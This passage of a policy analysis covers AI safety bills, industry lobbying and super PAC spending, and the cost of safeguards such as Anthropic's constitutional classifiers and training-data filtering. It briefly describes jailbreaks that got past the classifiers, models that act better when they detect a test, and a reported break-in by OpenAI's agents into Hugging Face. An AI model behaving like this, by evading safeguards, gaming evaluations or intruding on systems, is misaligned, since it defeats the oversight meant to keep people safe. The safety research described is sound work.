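The journalist Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, identified two false claims that dominated the firm's campaign. One was that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, when the bill required only reasonable assurance. The other was that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI. This second claim was exaggerated rather than invented, because the duty's wording in July was ambiguous.

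Both investors described the bill as a scheme by the market leaders to keep out small competitors. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it and that many opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the investors' predictions for startups were never tested.

### Lobbying budgets and Leading the Future

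Lobbying disclosures are a poor guide to what companies spent on SB 1047. In California, companies report which bills they lobbied on and the total they paid, but not the amount for each bill. Federal filings don't break down spending by bill either. OpenAI reported about $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic reported about $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, but it also lobbies on many other issues, including privacy and advertising.

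Much larger sums went to Leading the Future starting in August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts for 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on August 22, half attributed to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on September 12. Perplex AI, an entity linked to the search company Perplexity, gave $100,000, and nearly all the rest was bank interest.

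Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. By late November the super PAC and its affiliates had reported raising $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal election records. The network had claimed more than $125 million for 2025 alone, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). The difference may be pledges, or gifts to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

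OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections and that Brockman donates in a personal capacity, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Meta set up its own committees. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for one and $20 million for another, but only $1.9 million of actual spending, and it lists both as dormant in June 2026. The tracker names no author, so its figures are less reliable than the official filings.

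### The campaign against Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It entered the race in November 2025, while Governor Hochul was still deciding whether to sign his bill. Its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent $8.2 million against him. The advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees.

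Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Groups that favour stricter AI rules had spent over $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

It is hard to tell whether the spending against Bores caused his defeat. Lasher had the support of Hochul and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chances at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national coverage and probably some of the money spent on his behalf.

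The result did little to change policy either. Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE without attracting the same attacks (WYSU, 2026), and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores (Fortune, 2026). RAISE had been law for six months by then, so defeating its sponsor could not free any developer from complying with it. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. Transformer compares it to the more than $40 million that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. In the burden formula, such a campaign targets U, the cost of future laws.

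OpenAI publicly supported RAISE in December 2025, weeks after a super PAC funded by its president, Greg Brockman, had begun attacking the law's author. Brockman may simply disagree with his company's policy staff. After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to his donations, and he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

### Anthropic and the other side

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and is tied to three super PACs. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies it wanted were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It gave another $20 million later that year.

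According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, but disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Many news outlets had assumed that the gift would pay for election advertising. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election.

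The restriction matters less than it seems. Tax rules forbid a nonprofit of this kind from making election campaigns its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean half of its spending or more. Each dollar Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets the group spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections.

Those other people are mostly unknown. Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC that spent the most on Bores, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three-quarters of it from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Anthropic employees, who are among the named donors to the network's super PACs, gave about $3.2 million. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of that in May.

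### The November elections

By the groups' own or reported totals, Public First, which wanted stricter rules, outspent the industry's network, Leading the Future, in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI.

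Scott Wiener won a seat in the House. Public First had passed $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Leading the Future's worst defeat was Senator Darline Graham's loss in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points.

Both networks spent mainly on primaries and largely withdrew from competitive races in the autumn. Voters had turned against data centres and were increasingly worried about AI. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, who then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

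Because the network wants to prevent legislation, it can still do well with a modest number of allies in Congress. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," its spokesman Jesse Hunt said after the election.

### The spending beside the cost of compliance

The table divides the main sums by $1.11 million, the highest estimate of what RAISE would cost a developer in its first year.

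| Spending | Amount | Multiple of first-year RAISE cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, federal lobbying in 2024 | $1.76 million | 1.6 |
| Think Big, against Bores | $8.2 million | 7 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, to Leading the Future | $25 million | 23 |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40 million | 36 |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, to Leading the Future | $50 million | 45 |
| Leading the Future's network, total raised | $80.8 million | 73 |

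On the same estimate, compliance should cost less after the first year, at most $632,000 a year. The money spent against Bores would therefore have covered one developer's compliance with his law for about twelve years. It was also eight times the law's maximum fine for a first violation.

The gap narrows if the cost is counted for the whole industry. Suppose five developers each paid $1.11 million a year per state in California, New York and Illinois, with no work carried over between states. That comes to about $17 million a year. If each also paid $4.4 million for a yearly Illinois audit, ten times The Future Society's figure for an outside evaluation, the total would be about $39 million a year, nearly half of what Leading the Future's network raised over the election cycle. These assumptions are deliberately high, but they show that an industry could rationally spend tens of millions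 of dollars just to avoid compliance costs.

The donors' identities are better evidence against that explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz provided over 60% of the network's money, and their firm would have paid nothing to comply with any of the three laws. If they expected their $50 million to raise the chances of the outcome they wanted by 20 percentage points, they valued that outcome at $250 million or more. Their portion of the paperwork costs at the AI companies they invest in could not be that high, though their stakes in those companies could be worth that much to them.

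Their goal is less certain, because the network never campaigned only against frontier safety laws. It mainly wants a single federal framework that would override state rules, including those on consumer protection and liability. In May 2026 it backed Representative Obernolte in his primary, a few weeks before he released the draft that would have created such a framework. One of its committees, Building the Future, exists to support candidates who favour data centres. The wider network's spending clustered in Georgia, New York and Texas, where companies are building data centres, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A delay to one large data centre could cost an AI company far more than producing safety reports for a year.

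Anthropic's $40 million had several purposes too. Both announcements called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic spent 36 times the estimated cost of complying with RAISE to promote laws that would bind it. A high ratio of political spending to compliance cost appears among both supporters and opponents, so it shows only that the spender cares about something larger than compliance.

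Some donors may care about principle more than profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes of all kinds in this election cycle, mainly to help Republicans. Elon Musk, who had supported SB 1047, gave more than $445 million. One group that spent $2.5 million on Bores drew on AI workers and people connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Andreessen had set out the opposing view in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, a belief that gives someone a reason to fight a safety law even if complying with it costs nothing.

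## Which legal duties better safety techniques would make cheaper

Better safety techniques can make a law cheaper to obey only where the law requires technical work. A new way of blocking dangerous answers saves a developer money on safeguards, but the developer's lawyers still need just as long to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. SB 1047 required a great deal of technical work as well as paperwork, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept mostly the paperwork.

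The table covers nine duties from SB 1047. Developers publish almost no costs for individual duties, so most entries are inferences from what each duty requires.

| Duty | What drives its cost | Would better techniques lower it? | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff, legal advice | Hardly | Yes |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Researchers, outside experts, computing, delay | Partly, if software replaces human testers | Only as the developer's own framework provides |
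| Mitigate the dangers | Computing on every request, wrongful refusals, researchers, delay | Yes, by a lot | Only as the framework provides |
| Secure model weights | Security staff, equipment, slower work for researchers | Little | Only as the framework provides |
| Undergo audits | Auditors' fees, staff, protection of secrets | Slightly, if results become easier to check | No |
| Report incidents | Monitoring, staff on call, legal advice | Hardly | Yes |
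| Protect whistleblowers | Notices, a reporting channel, legal advice | No | Yes |
| Retain the ability to shut down | Engineering, backup plans | Hardly | No |
| Verify cloud customers | Cloud companies' staff, identity checks | No | No |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a thief who steals a model's weights gets the model without the filters around it. Better filters therefore do not make it cheaper to secure the weights.

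### Classifiers that block dangerous answers

The best cost figures are for classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a model's conversations and stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic published results for two generations of classifiers, a year apart. It was measuring its own product, so it had an interest in good results.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. One classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list allowed questions about common medicines, for example, but not about acquiring restricted chemicals. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14%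 without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The share of ordinary requests it refused also increased, by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

Attackers later found ways around this version. Some split a forbidden question across pieces of code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so its answer looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more computing.

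They then reduced the computation in two steps. First, a small classifier screened every conversation and passed about a tenth of them to a larger one. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

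The table shows the four versions compared. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Version | Computing, first generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
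| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and fairly credible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% compute overhead for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which is consistent with 3.5% of the original 23.7%, or about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, because the second-stage classifier uses about the same amount whichever model it protects.

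Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic announced. That figure compares the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in the first paper. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so the drop was about a third. The final version also refused slightly more than the two before it.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. These numbers are too small to show that it resists attack better than the two-stage version, where testers found five in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme eventually used automated tools and considerable effort to find an attack on the two-stage version that worked across many dangerous questions.

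### What the classifiers cost in a year

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing to serve its model to customers. It also spends 2,000 staff hours on incident reporting, at $395 an hour, the contract engineer's rate used earlier for New York's RAISE Act. The spending and hours are hypothetical, but the overheads come from Anthropic.

| Yearly cost | First version (23.7%) | Successor (about 1%) |
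|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | $237 million | $10 million |
| Incident reporting | $0.79 million | $0.79 million |
| Both | $237.8 million | $10.8 million |

The new classifiers save this developer $227 million a year but don't change the cost of its incident reports. For a developer that spent only $10 million on serving its model, the cost of classifiers would fall from $2.4 million to $100,000. Incident reporting would then cost about eight times as much as the classifiers.

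In this example, the first version costs more than 150 times the $1.5 million per model implied by The Future Society's compliance estimate, which left out mitigation. Safeguards could therefore have been by far the largest cost of complying with a law that required them. But Anthropic built its first classifiers to meet commitments in its own safety framework, so most of its savings would be on safety work it had already chosen to do.

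Cheaper safeguards can also raise the legal standard. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, Learned Hand's test of reasonable care would require a developer to run classifiers costing $237 million a year only if they cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least 2.4 percentage points. If the classifiers cost $10 million a year, a cut of 0.1 points is enough. Once the price falls, a developer that could have defended going without classifiers might lose that argument in court and have to spend $10 million a year it had not been spending.

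### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Classifiers do little for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Several of them worked at EleutherAI, which had complained a year earlier that SB 1047 would make developers responsible for altered copies of their models.

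The first step was to search the training text for words associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two such words and needed no further check. A small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples could then be used to determine which of the rest to remove. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing used for training. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, the filtering would cost less than $9,000.

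The percentage should be smaller for a frontier model, because training a model with 100 times as many parameters on the same text takes about 100 times as much computing, while filtering that text takes no more.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered material out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained them on about 550 billion tokens, and then tried to teach them what had been removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with no visible loss of other abilities. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Those earlier safeguards include circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material.

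The largest attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. If retraining costs as much per token as the original training, a proportionate attack on a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $55,000. The same calculation earlier gave about $1.50 for the computing needed to start changing an open model's behaviour. If the result held for frontier models, filtering would make such an attack too expensive for many casual users, though a well-funded group could still afford it.

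A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. The tests used harmless exam questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge, on models far smaller than those SB 1047 covered. Meta could have cited filtering as a cheap precaution that showed reasonable care, but filtering would not have established whether a release was safe.

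### Automated testing

Savings from automated testing are harder to measure because developers describe their methods but don't publish the costs. For each dangerous question, Sharma and colleagues had a model list the details a useful answer would contain, and a language model grader gave an answer one point for each detail it included. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from an unguarded model. If an expert spent five minutes reading each of the 198,000 attempts on the later classifiers, the work would take 16,500 hours.

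People still carried out the attacks. Their 1,736 hours on the final version would cost about $690,000 at the contract engineer's rate, though Anthropic offered bounties rather than wages. People also notice faults nobody thought to test for. During the first trial, investigating one tester's apparent success uncovered a server error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

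When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used an automated attacker that could keep trying for 400 turns. This added to the human work, which included testing by external organisations and an outside bug bounty that produced more than 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic also ran an automated alignment assessment, which looked for behaviour such as deception or helping users misuse the model, but gave no cost for it. Research by AI systems on how to align other AI systems might eventually make some of these dangers cheaper to test for and prevent. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much these techniques reduce the cost of meeting a legal duty.

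Even with better safeguards, developers would still need to test the underlying model, and better classifiers wouldn't make that test cheaper. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous if someone steals or tricks it, and a model may be harmless without refusing anything because it knows too little. To test without safeguards, a developer may have to build a special version of the model that never refuses. The second draft of the EU's Code called for developers to compare the risks with and without safeguards, but SB 1047 did not explicitly require this comparison.

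### Reports, notices and disclosure

Complying with most of SB 53 would cost about the same even with much better safety techniques. Companies would still have to write the framework, have lawyers check it, keep it up to date, and have someone available to meet the 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that threaten lives. The EU Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. To meet these deadlines, companies need staff who can establish what happened and lawyers who can decide how to classify it.

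Better monitoring might help developers find the facts of an incident faster, but it might also uncover more incidents to report. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Such records make an investigation easier but add storage and privacy work.

Whistleblower protection depends even less on safety techniques. SB 1047 and SB 53 both spell out how to inform employees of their rights, such as by posting notices at work and sending written ones every year. CSIS describes such protections as "low-cost", but New York's legislators removed them from RAISE.

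A language model could draft many of these documents and save some staff time, but that requires no advance in safety research. SB 53 also lets developers decide in their own frameworks which tests and safeguards to use, so a cheaper classifier would lower a company's safety spending but barely change the amount SB 53 adds to it.

### Why testing and safeguards can become more expensive

Some of these savings can disappear as models become more capable. The developer of a weaker model can argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, and capability tests may be enough to support this. Once a model can help with a biological attack, its developer has to show that its safeguards work against people determined to misuse it, which is much harder. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems, and that learning how would take significant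 research.

Rapid progress also makes test results go out of date. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use its model and has to prepare a new safety argument once that allowance runs out. If improvements that used to take a year arrived in four months, the developer would have to prepare a new argument three times a year.

A model that detects a test may behave better during it than it does with customers, so the developer needs more realistic tests or ways to check whether the model detected them. Bowen and colleagues warn that tests can show only a minimum level of danger even when the model does not detect them, since testers may fail to bring out everything it can do.

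Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows that a cheap safeguard can quickly become inadequate. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain this was enough for a model with much stronger scientific abilities. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model. All the classifiers together, including those for cyberattacks and attempts to copy the model's abilities, triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The earlier system refused 0.05% of requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the new classifiers clearly interrupted many more users.

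Anthropic's safeguards took staff as well as computing. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. After the government forced Anthropic to suspend the model, the company trained another classifier that blocked the reported attack in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on its later Opus models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, which gives them much more text to process during long tasks.

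Further research made the biology safeguards less disruptive. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with help from outside experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched with the cruder classifier because waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Under the middle assumption used earlier for the cost of delay, each week of waiting would have cost about $125 million, more than twelve times the annual cost of the cheaper classifiers in the example.

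## Whether cheaper safety methods would have changed the outcome

Anthropic published its cheap classifiers in 2026, more than a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. With such methods in 2024, developers could have met the bill's technical duties at lower cost. The bill might still not have become law, because many of its opponents had no compliance costs and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

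### The argument in premises

The argument that cheaper safety would have changed the outcome has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more safety work a bill required, the harder companies fought it.
2. Better methods would have made that work cheaper.
3. Lower costs would have won over enough opponents, or enough politicians, to change the result.
4. Therefore the bills would have passed, or passed in a stronger form.

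Opposition was only loosely linked to cost. SB 1047 required more safety work than SB 53 and met more resistance, but it also had larger penalties and a ban on risky releases. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have paid similar amounts to comply with SB 1047, yet they disagreed about the amended bill. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood, but called its own safety framework "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model.

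Published estimates may miss part of the cost of safety rules. The blog post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes a claim that American rules would add only 1% to 2% to developers' costs, arguing that the figure would be that low only if evaluators' work stayed strictly separate from researchers' work. If evaluators also interrupt researchers, faster tests would save more than the estimates suggest.

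Better safety methods make technical duties cheaper to meet, but they hardly reduce the cost of legal work and paperwork. The argument that cheaper methods would have changed the outcome is weakest where it assumes that the savings would have changed anyone's vote or signature.

### Direct and indirect routes

The direct route is a smaller compliance bill. There are also three indirect routes, which could matter more.

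Proven safety methods could supply the missing standards. Anthropic wrote in the same letter that enforcing rules before harm occurs might make sense in "a more mature industry where best practices are known". If researchers had already agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear that California would enforce the wrong test.

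Better safeguards could also make a catastrophe less likely, and so reduce expected liability. Victims can sue even without a frontier AI law, so developers would get much of this benefit whether or not a bill passed. Better safeguards should therefore soften opposition to a bill only to the extent that they reduce the liability the bill itself adds.

Finally, safeguards that survive retraining, such as filtered training data, would give open-weight developers a way to comply.

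The table shows how these routes would affect the hypothetical company whose burden, B, was $80.7 million, if better methods eliminated compliance costs and halved both the chance of a delay and the chance of a large judgment.

| Route | Term | Saving | Remaining B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free compliance | C, compliance cost | $1.5 million | $79.2 million |
| Accepted tests | D, delay | $9.6 million | $71.1 million |
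| Fewer catastrophes | pL, liability | $5 million | $75.7 million |
| All three | | $16.1 million | $64.6 million |

A campaign that cut the bill's chances by 20 percentage points would still be worth almost $13 million to this company. The open-weight route would save it nothing, because its models are closed. For Meta, that route would reduce D, since a release ban can mean an indefinite delay.

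Cheaper methods could raise or lower the largest term, U, which is the cost of stricter rules that the law makes more likely. They would make some of those rules cheaper to follow. If they halved the cost of the later rules from $1 billion to $500 million, B would fall to $39.6 million. This is the best argument that cost matters, because much of the industry's fear of future laws may be about expensive safety work. But if legislators responded to cheap tests by demanding more of them, U would rise. If the added chance of stricter rules rose from 5% to 6.6%, that would cancel all the savings in the table.

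### What happened with the ozone layer

Environmental treaties are the best-known precedent for the cost argument. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer, but rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) attributes the difference mainly to how American officials saw the costs and benefits to their own country. They thought the benefits of protecting the ozone layer far exceeded the costs, and prominent analyses suggested the reverse for Kyoto. American companies also led the development of substitutes for CFCs.

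The history of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, fits the argument less well. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when estimates of ozone loss had fallen and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to new rules. After scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, stricter American regulation looked likely, and in 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, even though its substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs.

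The substitutes' high price was part of their appeal to DuPont, which made little profit on CFCs. Customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont therefore had a large G in the burden formula, meaning large gains from a rule. DuPont (1986) said in a position statement that it could introduce alternatives in about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive. The prospect of regulation thus helped bring the substitutes to market, whereas in the argument about AI, the safety methods come before regulation.

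The post *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* expresses the hope that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, will go from a cost to a commercial advantage, as solar and wind power did. But it says that policy support, along with research and scale, made clean energy cheap.

### SB 1047 in 2024

California's legislature passed SB 1047 even though cheaper safety methods weren't available, so the bill needed only Governor Newsom's signature to become law. It got 49 votes in the Assembly, five short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

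Better testing would not have answered Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it selected models by size. But that objection may not have been decisive, since a year later he signed SB 53 with the same compute threshold. By then OpenAI, Google and Meta had stopped openly fighting Wiener's legislation. The strongest argument for a different outcome is that cheap, proven safety methods would have made those three companies neutral in 2024, and that Newsom would then have signed the bill.

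OpenAI's opposition is the main evidence against the view that cheaper safety methods would have changed the outcome. In its letter, OpenAI asked for federal rules and criticised hardly any of the bill's duties, so a cheaper way to meet those duties would not have given it what it asked for. Google's reasons are harder to judge from the parts of its letter that became public. Meta might have softened its opposition if data filtering had worked on a model as large as Llama, but researchers have shown that it works only on much smaller models. Zoe Lofgren would have lost one of her main objections, that the science of evaluation was immature.

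With cheaper safety methods, Anthropic might have supported the bill outright, but Newsom had rejected it even with Anthropic's cautious approval. Andreessen Horowitz would have saved nothing on compliance. Newsom would therefore probably still have vetoed the bill, although the decision would have been much closer if all three large companies had been neutral.

### Europe in 2023 and 2025

Cheaper safety methods could have made more difference by lowering compliance costs in Europe in 2023, because compliance takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. On The Future Society's figures, halving the cost of all evaluations for a model trained with 10^24 operations would have cut compliance costs from about 1.3% of the investment to about 1%. The €360,000 for documentation and quality management would have stayed the same.

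If safety methods had been cheaper, Mistral might have lobbied less hard over the EU's AI Act, and so might the French government. But France, Germany and Italy could not block the Act alone, since a blocking minority in the EU's Council needs at least four governments. They accepted binding duties in December 2023 without any breakthrough in testing, so cheaper methods could at most have produced a stronger Act or an earlier deal.

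The 2025 Code of Practice is the case that better methods would most plausibly have strengthened. With more qualified evaluators and accepted tests, its drafters could have set a common pass mark and dropped the exception for developers that cannot find outside experts. Google would still have worried about delays and trade secrets, but no single company could veto the Code, which went ahead even though Meta refused to sign.

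### The state and federal bills of 2026

Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require yearly audits, so cheaper methods could have removed little opposition there. In Massachusetts, accepted tests would have answered Google's complaint about missing standards, and faster tests would have reduced the delays OpenAI feared. But the legislature's negotiators, and then Governor Healey, decide on the bill.

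Standards have mattered less for milder laws. In June 2025 the experts Newsom had commissioned still found no "rigorous science of AI evaluation" (Bommasani et al.), but he signed SB 53 three months later. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed that NIST write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her plan would also require independent audits before release, a demanding duty that depends on standards NIST has yet to write.

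Whether a federal bill becomes law depends on President Trump and the senators needed to end a filibuster. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Even if all the Democrats agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch law.

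Cheaper safety methods might not have changed Trump's position. They could have addressed his complaint that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, but according to WLRN, he also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If he saw no benefit in preventing a catastrophe, he had little reason to accept even a small cost.

Other obstacles in Congress have little to do with industry's costs. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxation, and that some want the government to charter AI companies much as it charters banks. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that a safety group thought the Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

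### When cheap methods make a law look unnecessary

Cheap methods could also weaken the case for a law, because legislators might see no reason to require good safeguards that every developer already used. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this idea in experiments that told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An earlier version of the paper (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reported that it appeared only when nearly all did.

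The condition about participation matters because AI developers might adopt safeguards unevenly. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, cautious laboratories adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and move ahead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) If that is right, the case for a law would remain strong despite voluntary safety measures, and the experiments suggest those measures would do little to reduce demand for one. The experiments concerned pollution, though, and people may react differently to a danger that has not yet caused a disaster.

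A law can be easier to pass when developers already do what it requires, as Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 suggests. Cheap safety methods might have helped a demanding bill in the same way, but only after developers had adopted them widely.

### Incidents and public alarm

Positions may have shifted in 2026 because safeguards had become cheaper in some respects, or because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to WLRN, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the break-in when they announced a bill that would have NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents. On September 15, OpenAI endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate.

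Some of the new proposals were also stricter than the laws that had passed. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Cheaper safety methods cannot explain why this requirement returned, because better techniques had hardly lowered the cost of meeting it.

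Alarm about AI explains Anthropic's behaviour better than falling safety costs do. CNA reports that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown because he thought AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" within a year. Some safeguards also became more disruptive that year, including for users of Fable 5 at its launch.

Alarm cannot explain the whole shift. OpenAI supported New York's law in December 2025 and the Illinois audits in May 2026, both before the break-in, and the draft behind the FRONTIER Act came out in June. The election evidence is also mixed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, but that figure combines worries about AI with complaints about data centres, which voters restricted in more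 than 40 ballot measures.

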